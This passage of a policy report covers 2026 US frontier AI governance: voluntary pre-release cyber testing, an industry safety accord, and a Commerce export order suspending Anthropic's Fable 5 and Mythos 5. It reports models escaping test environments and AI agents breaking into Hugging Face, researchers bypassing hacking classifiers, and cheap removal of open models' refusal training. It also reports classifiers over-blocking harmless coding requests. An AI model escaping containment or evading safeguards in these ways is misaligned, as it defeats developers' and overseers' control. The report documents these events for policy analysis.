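The order differs from President Biden's in which models it covers and what information officials seek. Its threshold is based on cyber capability rather than training compute, so an efficiently trained model can qualify. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not qualify unless it also passes the cyber threshold. CAISI's agreements can cover biology. The order gives CAISI's parent institute a consulting role but doesn't mention CAISI itself.

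### One model goes through the process

Suppose an American company is finishing a model in January 2027 and thinks the model may be a covered frontier model. The order sets no deadline for the NSA's decision and no length for the trusted partners' early access, so the dates for both below are invented.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 January | The company asks the government whether the model is covered. |
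| 4 to 20 January | Officials run the classified tests. |
| 20 January | The NSA's director designates the model as covered. |
| 25 January | The company gives the government access. It also begins choosing trusted partners with officials. |
| 24 February | The 30 days end. A bank, a power company and a maker of operating systems receive the model and start looking for flaws in their own software. |
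| 24 March | The company releases the model to the public. |

The process takes 79 days, including the government's 30 days of access. The company could shorten the process by contacting officials earlier in training, since the order lets it ask about models still under development, but the answer might not hold for the finished model.

The company could also have declined at any step. If it had never asked in January, the order would have given nobody the power to demand the model or fine the company. If it had asked and the NSA had designated the model, it could still have released the model the next day.

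If the testers find in February that the model can shut down a power grid, they can tell the company, warn the grid's operators and ask for stronger safeguards. Section 3 doesn't let them stop the release in March. The company would be unwise to ignore the warning, because if someone then used the model to cause harm, a court might hold the company's knowledge of the danger against it.

### The unpublished framework

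The agencies' 60-day deadline was 1 August. The White House told reporters that the framework had met it, but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the framework tests the hacking abilities of advanced American models. The text was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

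There are good reasons to classify the tests. Attackers could learn from a published set of hacking tasks, and developers could train a model on the tasks or adjust it to score just below the threshold. Those reasons don't apply to the framework's procedures, so the government could safely publish how long the NSA takes to decide, what happens when a company disputes a designation, and whether a modified model needs a new test. Without those details, a company outside the early discussions can't plan for the process, and Congress can't easily judge whether it works.

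Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their latest models for government review in June, when the White House was urging Meta to do the same. The framework was not final until more than a month later, so these companies were cooperating under other arrangements.

The government has asked companies for more than the order mentions. In September, the White House asked to test new models before Britain's institute does. Companies can still refuse, but officials who treat such a request as standing policy clearly expect them to agree.

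### The accord of 29 September 2026

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments, and some technology leaders were calling for slower development. On 29 September Trump met the heads of several companies at the White House and signed a two-page document with them, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Six companies signed it:

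- Google (Sundar Pichai)
- Anthropic (Dario Amodei)
- Meta (Mark Zuckerberg)
- OpenAI (Greg Brockman)
- xAI (Elon Musk)
- Nvidia (Jensen Huang)

Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the White House commitments of July 2023, are not on the list.

The text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of controls. First, they monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent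 outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and sees that the company acts on them.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The document states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies promised to adopt them either way.

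This structure resembles how banks manage financial risk, with one team controlling the risk, another checking the first, and auditors and directors above them. It addresses the problem of managers dismissing employees' warnings, since an auditor who reports to the board might take them more seriously. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

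The accord leaves the most important choices to the companies, including how strict the controls are, who the auditor is and how soon to fix a problem. The auditor checks whether controls operate "as intended", so a company with weak controls could still get a good report. None of the four layers requires the company to send the auditor's findings to the government or publish them. The layers also don't cover protecting weights from theft, which was in the 2023 commitments, or giving the government a model before release.

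Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. When asked how the government would respond to misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. As Duball notes, he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the most likely federal enforcer of such promises. State attorneys general can also sue over misleading promises, and a signed accord gives them another promise to compare with a company's conduct.

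Opinions of the accord depended largely on what people expected to follow it. Vice President JD Vance presented it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*) called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that left other questions open. Zuckerberg called it "a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

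A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton's appointment, like the NSA's part in the June order, gave intelligence officials a central role in federal AI policy.

### "Super Intelligence" becomes the federal term

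The force's name came from Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on the same day as the accord. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports, policies and other non-statutory documents.

For now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. The order uses an existing statute's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. In federal documents, "Super Intelligence" therefore includes spam filters. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, and the bill in Congress to ban it uses the word in roughly that sense.

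The order left the wording of existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). It did not add or remove any duties for developers. Wiley expects practical problems later if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance documents. The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). A new definition could matter more than the new name because it might change which systems existing federal laws cover.

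*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that use of the term "Super Intelligence" was still uneven in early December. A State Department page on its supply-chain initiative calls the project an effort on Super Intelligence, then refers to "AI" four times. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for models that come close to superintelligence.

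### Is a voluntary scheme enough?

Much of the criticism of Executive Order 14409 concerns the NSA, which sets the threshold and also decides which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch the agency's mistakes. She proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and government contracts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision.

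These centres would be independent of the companies but less independent of the government, since the Defense Department already pays them for other work and the NSA is part of that department. They could still catch technical errors, such as a test that a model failed only because the testers set it up badly, but they would be less likely to challenge the NSA on policy. The NSA has its own interest in these models because it both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both.

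Liu also objects that the order has no public criteria for trusted partners. Without them, officials could favour companies they like. If a bank gets a model weeks before its competitors, it can repair its systems first. She wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Such criteria would be easy to adopt because they would reveal nothing about the classified tests. For example, water utilities above a certain size could qualify.

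Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the resources to review every model that might be waiting. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in the 2024 budget year, a small fraction of what one frontier training run costs. The NSA has far more money and staff, but it tests only cyber ability under the scheme, so testing for biological risks and loss of control depends more heavily on CAISI.

The arguments for keeping the scheme voluntary are speed and trust. The administration set it up in two months without a statute, while Congress was deadlocked on AI. Companies may also share more when officials can't use what they learn to block a product. For example, CAISI found the ChatGPT Agent flaws by working with OpenAI, which had good reason to fix them quickly. Frazier and Rozenshtein considered even the 90-day draft worthwhile despite its drawbacks. They argued that without a formal process,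 the government would get access through private channels on terms that changed from case to case, and a serious cyberattack would push it to make hasty rules.

These arguments strongly support having the scheme, but they give less support for relying on it alone. Voluntary testing works while developers want the government's goodwill, but it fails when a company believes a test will embarrass it or make it lose a lead. Anthropic had worked with Britain's institute for years before it released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for testing. Requiring developers to notify the government of covered models and allow a short test would catch such cases, and the government would not have to be given the power to block a release.

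Neither voluntary nor mandatory testing before release would have prevented the incidents of July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, and the order's process measures a model's hacking ability rather than its developer's ability to contain it. The September accord covers containment but lets the companies choose who checks it.

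## The export order against Anthropic's models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order creating a voluntary testing scheme, the Commerce Department used export law to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. The export order lasted 18 days. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, no government had previously caused a company to suspend general access to a model.

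### Release and shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

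Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, still found a way around them. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the administration about the problem on 11 June, according to Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*.

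The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

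At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. "Until further notice", the company needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic disabled both models that night but left its older models online.

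### Why Americans lost access too

To obey the order and still serve Americans, Anthropic would have had to identify which users were foreign persons, a term that also covers companies not incorporated in the United States. An AI company may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but these do not distinguish an American in Chicago from a Canadian there on a work visa. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

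Passport checks would have taken time to build and would still have let some people through. Anthropic put the model's audience at hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign and the checks stopped 99.9 per cent of those, 100,000 would still get access, and the company could face a penalty for each.

Many people also reached the models through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients to look for internal tools, automated agents and sales platforms that passed prompts to Fable 5. If an American bank held the account and a contractor in Toronto typed the prompts, Anthropic could have verified the bank without learning anything about the contractor.

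The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a ban could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told Schneider that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export controls because of the effect on American business. Lutnick's letter had no such exemption.

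Anthropic could apply for licences, but the regulation cited in the letter tells officials to review applications with a presumption of denial.

### Negotiation and withdrawal, 14 to 30 June

On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, joined them, and talks continued almost daily.

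In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick eased the order by allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list named more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick could change the list at any time. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

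For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could work on the version with fewer safeguards but not on Fable 5, which had more. That makes little sense if officials saw the engineer as the risk, and more sense if they worried mainly about how many strangers could try to break Fable 5's safeguards.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely.

| Period | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
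|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Selected Glasswing partners | The public |
| After the order of 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| After the letter of 26 June | Approved US institutions, as Anthropic reconnected them | Nobody |
| From 1 July | Approved US institutions, with wider access under discussion | The public |

By then Anthropic had made one technical change, a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and sent them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some users complained that the returned model handled coding and basic biology questions worse than before.

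DW lists three commitments by Anthropic in the withdrawal letter, which Reuters saw: to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. In its announcement, Anthropic offered officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research.

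No statute required any of this. The order gave the government leverage over models that Anthropic had not yet built, and some of that leverage remained after the order was withdrawn. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it was still coordinating with officials over which Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

### How dangerous was the weakness?

Lutnick's letter said that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but gave no technical details. Sacks said the weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had prioritized keeping a consumer product on the market over safety.

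Anthropic reran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If those results are right, blocking Fable 5 did not keep the abilities described in the report from foreign intelligence services, which could use a Chinese model instead.

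But the tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Officials could reasonably fear that if one method worked within days of release, someone would soon find a better one. The safeguards restricted a model that, by Anthropic's own account, could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic replied that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once. In its view, Amazon's researchers had only got the model to answer probably harmless requests that the classifiers blocked as a precaution.

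The disagreement was partly about what a narrow failure implies about the chance of a broad one, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic later began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same things. The scale would give officials a better basis for deciding whether to act than a contested demonstration, but the companies drafting it would benefit from lenient scores.

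The letter also covered Mythos 5, although only vetted partners had it and the reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards. Semafor's reporting suggests Mythos 5 was included because American officials were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

Some observers suspected that the order was revenge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. This hostility may have made officials less patient, but Amazon's role suggests that revenge was not the whole explanation, since Amazon had invested in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to invent a danger.

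### The two powers in the letter

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions other than classification 4E091, the unenforced control on model weights. That control would not have covered customers who used a model over the internet.

#### Emerging technologies

The Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4817) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The Secretary of Commerce may do this through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

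That wording fits an is-informed letter well, but the power applies only to technology that the government has already identified through a process involving several departments. As part of that process, the government must allow a period for public comment and consider whether controls would work and how they would affect development in the United States. It could not have completed those steps for Fable 5 in the three days after the model's release. The government might have argued that an earlier review had identified a broader category of AI, or that "interim" controls are meant to let it act before a review ends. The second argument is weak because the sentence allows interim controls only on technology "identified pursuant to" the process.

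Section 4817 also forbids the Secretary to use it against exports protected by 50 U.S.C. 1702(b). These include "informational materials", which are protected to keep sanctions from blocking the exchange of ideas. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this protection as a limit on sanctions law that the export regulations lack, but Congress also applied it to controls under section 4817. A lawsuit against the order raised the still-open question of whether a model or its answers count as informational materials.

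#### Military intelligence

The second provision is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item under the regulations, even one not on the control list, if there is an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence end user of certain countries will get it. Those countries are China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and others such as Iran and North Korea. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU.

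The difficulty with the order is its reach, since it required a licence for a nurse in Canada as much as for an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for fearing diversion, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The government could answer that a GRU officer can open an account from Canada under a false name, so a ban limited to Russia would achieve nothing. That is a sensible point about enforcement, but reading "specific exports" to cover every transfer to every foreigner still stretches the words a long way.

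### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Both powers apply only if there is an export or a similar transfer. If a customer in Paris sends a question to Fable 5 on a server in Virginia and gets an answer, the weights stay in Virginia. To call this an export, the government has to say whether the customer received the model or the answer.

#### The model

Export controls would clearly apply if Anthropic had sent the weights to Paris. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. The controls probably also cover foreign employees in California who work directly with the weights, since giving them access would be a deemed export. The case is harder for the customer in Paris, who never sees the weights or the source code.

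Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release* (2016), a release occurs when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or receives either through a spoken or written exchange. When the bureau adopted this definition, it said that potential access was not enough, because it reveals nothing.

BIS had also told cloud companies for years that access to a computer was different from receiving what was on it. An advisory opinion (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009) concluded that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. Providers therefore did not have to ask for customers' nationality, but they did need a licence if they knew that their service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. DeButts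 (2014) summarised the opinion for cloud companies as meaning that the provider is not the exporter of files that users choose to send. BIS issued another opinion, on cloud computing and deemed exports, in January 2011.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is closer to the Fable case. It concerned customers who used a program on an American server without downloading it. They sent in data, and the server processed it and returned the result. BIS found no export of the software and no basis for requiring a licence for it, even when some of the users were foreign governments. The same description fits a chatbot, where the data is a prompt. All three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

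The government had two ways to distinguish the earlier BIS opinions. First, BIS wrote in the 2014 opinion that "there may be export of technology in this context", so it had not ruled out such an export. Second, Anthropic's service is closer to an expert's help than to rented computing power. In the 2009 opinion, BIS had treated certain technical assistance from a provider as technology subject to the regulations, though it was referring to instructions for using the service.

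It could also point to distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic had accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The argument is that giving access amounts to releasing the model if access lets a rival copy much of its ability. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. An expert can sometimes laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016) expressly excludes object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer is hardly a release of the model just because distillation is possible.

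The comparison is strongest for foreigners inside the United States, since sending object code abroad can still be an export. For the customer in Paris, the 2014 opinion is the better argument, because no code leaves the server. Distillation also takes many thousands of questions, so it might justify limits on suspicious accounts, but not a ban on asking a single question.

Another possible defence for Anthropic was that the regulations do not cover software that its owner has published widely. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this defence plausible. It is awkward for a closed-weight model, because Anthropic would have to say that it had distributed Fable 5 to the public while also saying that its customers never received it.

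#### The answer

The alternative is to treat the model's answer as the export. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use an item, and Rozenshtein argues that this could cover a model's output if it helped someone build or operate controlled hacking software. The answer plainly crosses the border and is a written exchange.

This is the government's better theory, but the letter doesn't match it. Lutnick restricted the two models rather than a category of answers, and didn't identify the controlled items that the answers might help to make. Most of Fable 5's answers were presumably about things like spreadsheets and essays. To justify restricting those too, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the reliability of the safeguards is already in dispute. The theory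 would also be hard to confine to one company, since any chatbot can give a technical answer that someone might connect to a controlled item.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority to cover foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not yet have that authority. This is only modest evidence, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that an agency already claims. But together with BIS's own opinions, it made the order hard to defend as applied to ordinary customers. Commerce had a much stronger case for controlling who could handle the weights.

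Sanctions law was not an easy substitute. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but it does so under a different statute and has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

Legion LegalTech, a start-up that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in the week of 22 June. It asked a federal court to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. Lutnick withdrew the order about a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

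### A private letter and no outside review

BIS has often used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these letters are private and frequently come before a public rule. While a letter about one buyer affects a few transactions, the June letter cut off a service used around the world. The service's customers learned of the letter from Anthropic.

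On 18 June, House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked what evidence showed a military-intelligence risk, whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and how long Anthropic had been given to respond. They also asked whether the department had followed the process in section 4817 and what would persuade it to restore access.

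Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, addressed some of this at a House hearing in July, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review licence applications, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

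That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have believed this and still considered the risk unacceptable because of what the model could do without the safeguards. But outsiders can't tell whether the government weighed the evidence badly or knew something Anthropic did not without seeing the assessment that Kessler relied on.

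Speed is the best argument for the letter. It can take effect within hours, and the department can withdraw it just as fast. By contrast, McGuire recalled that the Biden administration spent a year discussing the Diffusion Rule. An attacker who finds a serious flaw in a popular model could exploit it before a comment period ends. A Commerce spokesman, Benno Kass, defended the government's handling of the case by citing how much it had done "in just two weeks". McGuire thought the security problem was real and extremely difficult to regulate, but he called the process chaotic and said he didn't know whether this weakness had needed a fix within half a day.

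Congress could limit an emergency power without slowing it down. For example, it could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to give the developer written reasons within two days and end the suspension after two weeks unless other departments agreed to renew it. These limits would not have delayed the shutdown on 12 June, but they would have required Commerce to explain its decision while hundreds of millions of people waited.

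In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set by statute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a similar power earlier that month, with protection against political favouritism.

### What the order left behind

Before the order ended, it also affected OpenAI. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. No public order required this, but OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose its best product overnight. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step, and a wider release followed in July.

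At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. His answer suggests that a company that declines the voluntary tests may have to obtain a licence under a different law.

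BIS doesn't publish its is-informed letters, so outsiders can't be sure whether it has sent one to another AI developer. A developer that receives a letter may also prefer to comply quietly, particularly if its model isn't yet on sale and no customers would notice. Shortly after the June order, the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities.

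Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models. Mayer Brown suggested that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish the technical features that worry it, so that every developer would know the standard in advance. BIS's next major rule on the subject, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), appeared in November. According to BIS's summary, it restricts foreign data centres that rent advanced chips to companies from China and other countries of concern. The summary includes no test for when access to a model itself needs a licence.

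The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill proposed in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security directly order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Officials would not have to argue that a chatbot's reply is an export. But they could use this power only after a catastrophe, whereas in June the government acted on a weakness that, as far as Anthropic knew, had not yet harmed anyone.

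## Whether openly published weights can be controlled, 2024 to 2026

The June order worked because Anthropic held the weights of Fable 5 and could switch the model off. If Anthropic had published them, the order would have had no effect on anyone who already had a copy. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Lawfare reported that Zhipu promoted it as a model any company could download and run on its own hardware, across borders.

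Most duties in frontier AI laws assume that the developer can still act after release. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies and may learn of an incident only from the news. Users can also train the safeguards away. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a congressional report of November 2026 estimated that this cost $4,400 for one Zhipu model, whose refusal rate fell from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel had already warned in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that existing governance was not equipped for models that nobody can recall.

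### Published material and export law

US export regulations generally don't apply to published material. Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.7, technology or software counts as published once the public can obtain it without restrictions on sharing it further, so a free download page is enough. The 2025 control on weights, 4E091, exempted open models on the same principle.

This exclusion is a regulation, so BIS could narrow it without a vote in Congress. BIS already controls some published encryption software unless the publisher meets certain conditions. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their customers are, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. The claim about open access is hard to dispute, because a developer that has to approve each download is no longer publishing the model. Requiring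 an export licence for open weights would therefore in practice ban their publication.

### The 2024 review and what has changed since

Executive Order 14110 asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. In July 2024, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its response, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. According to the accompanying fact sheet (NTIA, 2024), the government should monitor for risks but not restrict the weights of systems then available. Open weights let small companies, researchers and non-profit groups build on work they could not afford to repeat.

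NTIA acknowledged that its review offered "relatively little insight" into later models, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It also said that even with a perfect forecast of performance, the marginal risk, meaning the danger that open release adds to what already exists, would be extremely difficult to measure. NTIA therefore wanted officials to prepare possible responses to different risks in advance.

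Open models have since become much more capable. According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier.

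The chairmen of two House committees cite the Zhipu result in the November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) as evidence that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But five months is close to six and falls within the British estimate, so the result is better evidence that the gap is short than that it has closed.

The gap may be smaller in ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the Chinese company's open model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 58.2 per cent. Those are Moonshot's own figures, and Anthropic has stronger models than Opus 5.5.

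CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that governments should consider what Chinese systems can do, not only how far behind they are. A steady gap supports its case. The British institute reported on 1 December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest network. If open models stay four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model with that ability between April and July 2027.

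Attackers are already using weaker models. The House report cites public reports that whoever breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

### Where a government could still act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A government could act before publication, target the companies that host models or help people use them, or target the supply of chips.

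#### Before publication

A government can require domestic developers to test their models and forbid them to publish any that fail. An article in Tech Policy Press supports such a ban, arguing that mandatory safety reviews mean little unless dangerous models stay off the market. Such a U.S. rule could keep an American company's weights private, but it would not bind a company in Beijing, and most of the capable open models are Chinese.

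A strict American rule could therefore hold back American open models and let Chinese ones dominate. Congress has instead been advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). An open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argues that open weights increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier.

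*Responsibility follows control*, an essay of July 2026, would allow officials to block a release only on extraordinary evidence, and only when product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. That standard is sensible because blocking releases could badly damage legitimate research. It also requires officials to test the model before anyone can download it.

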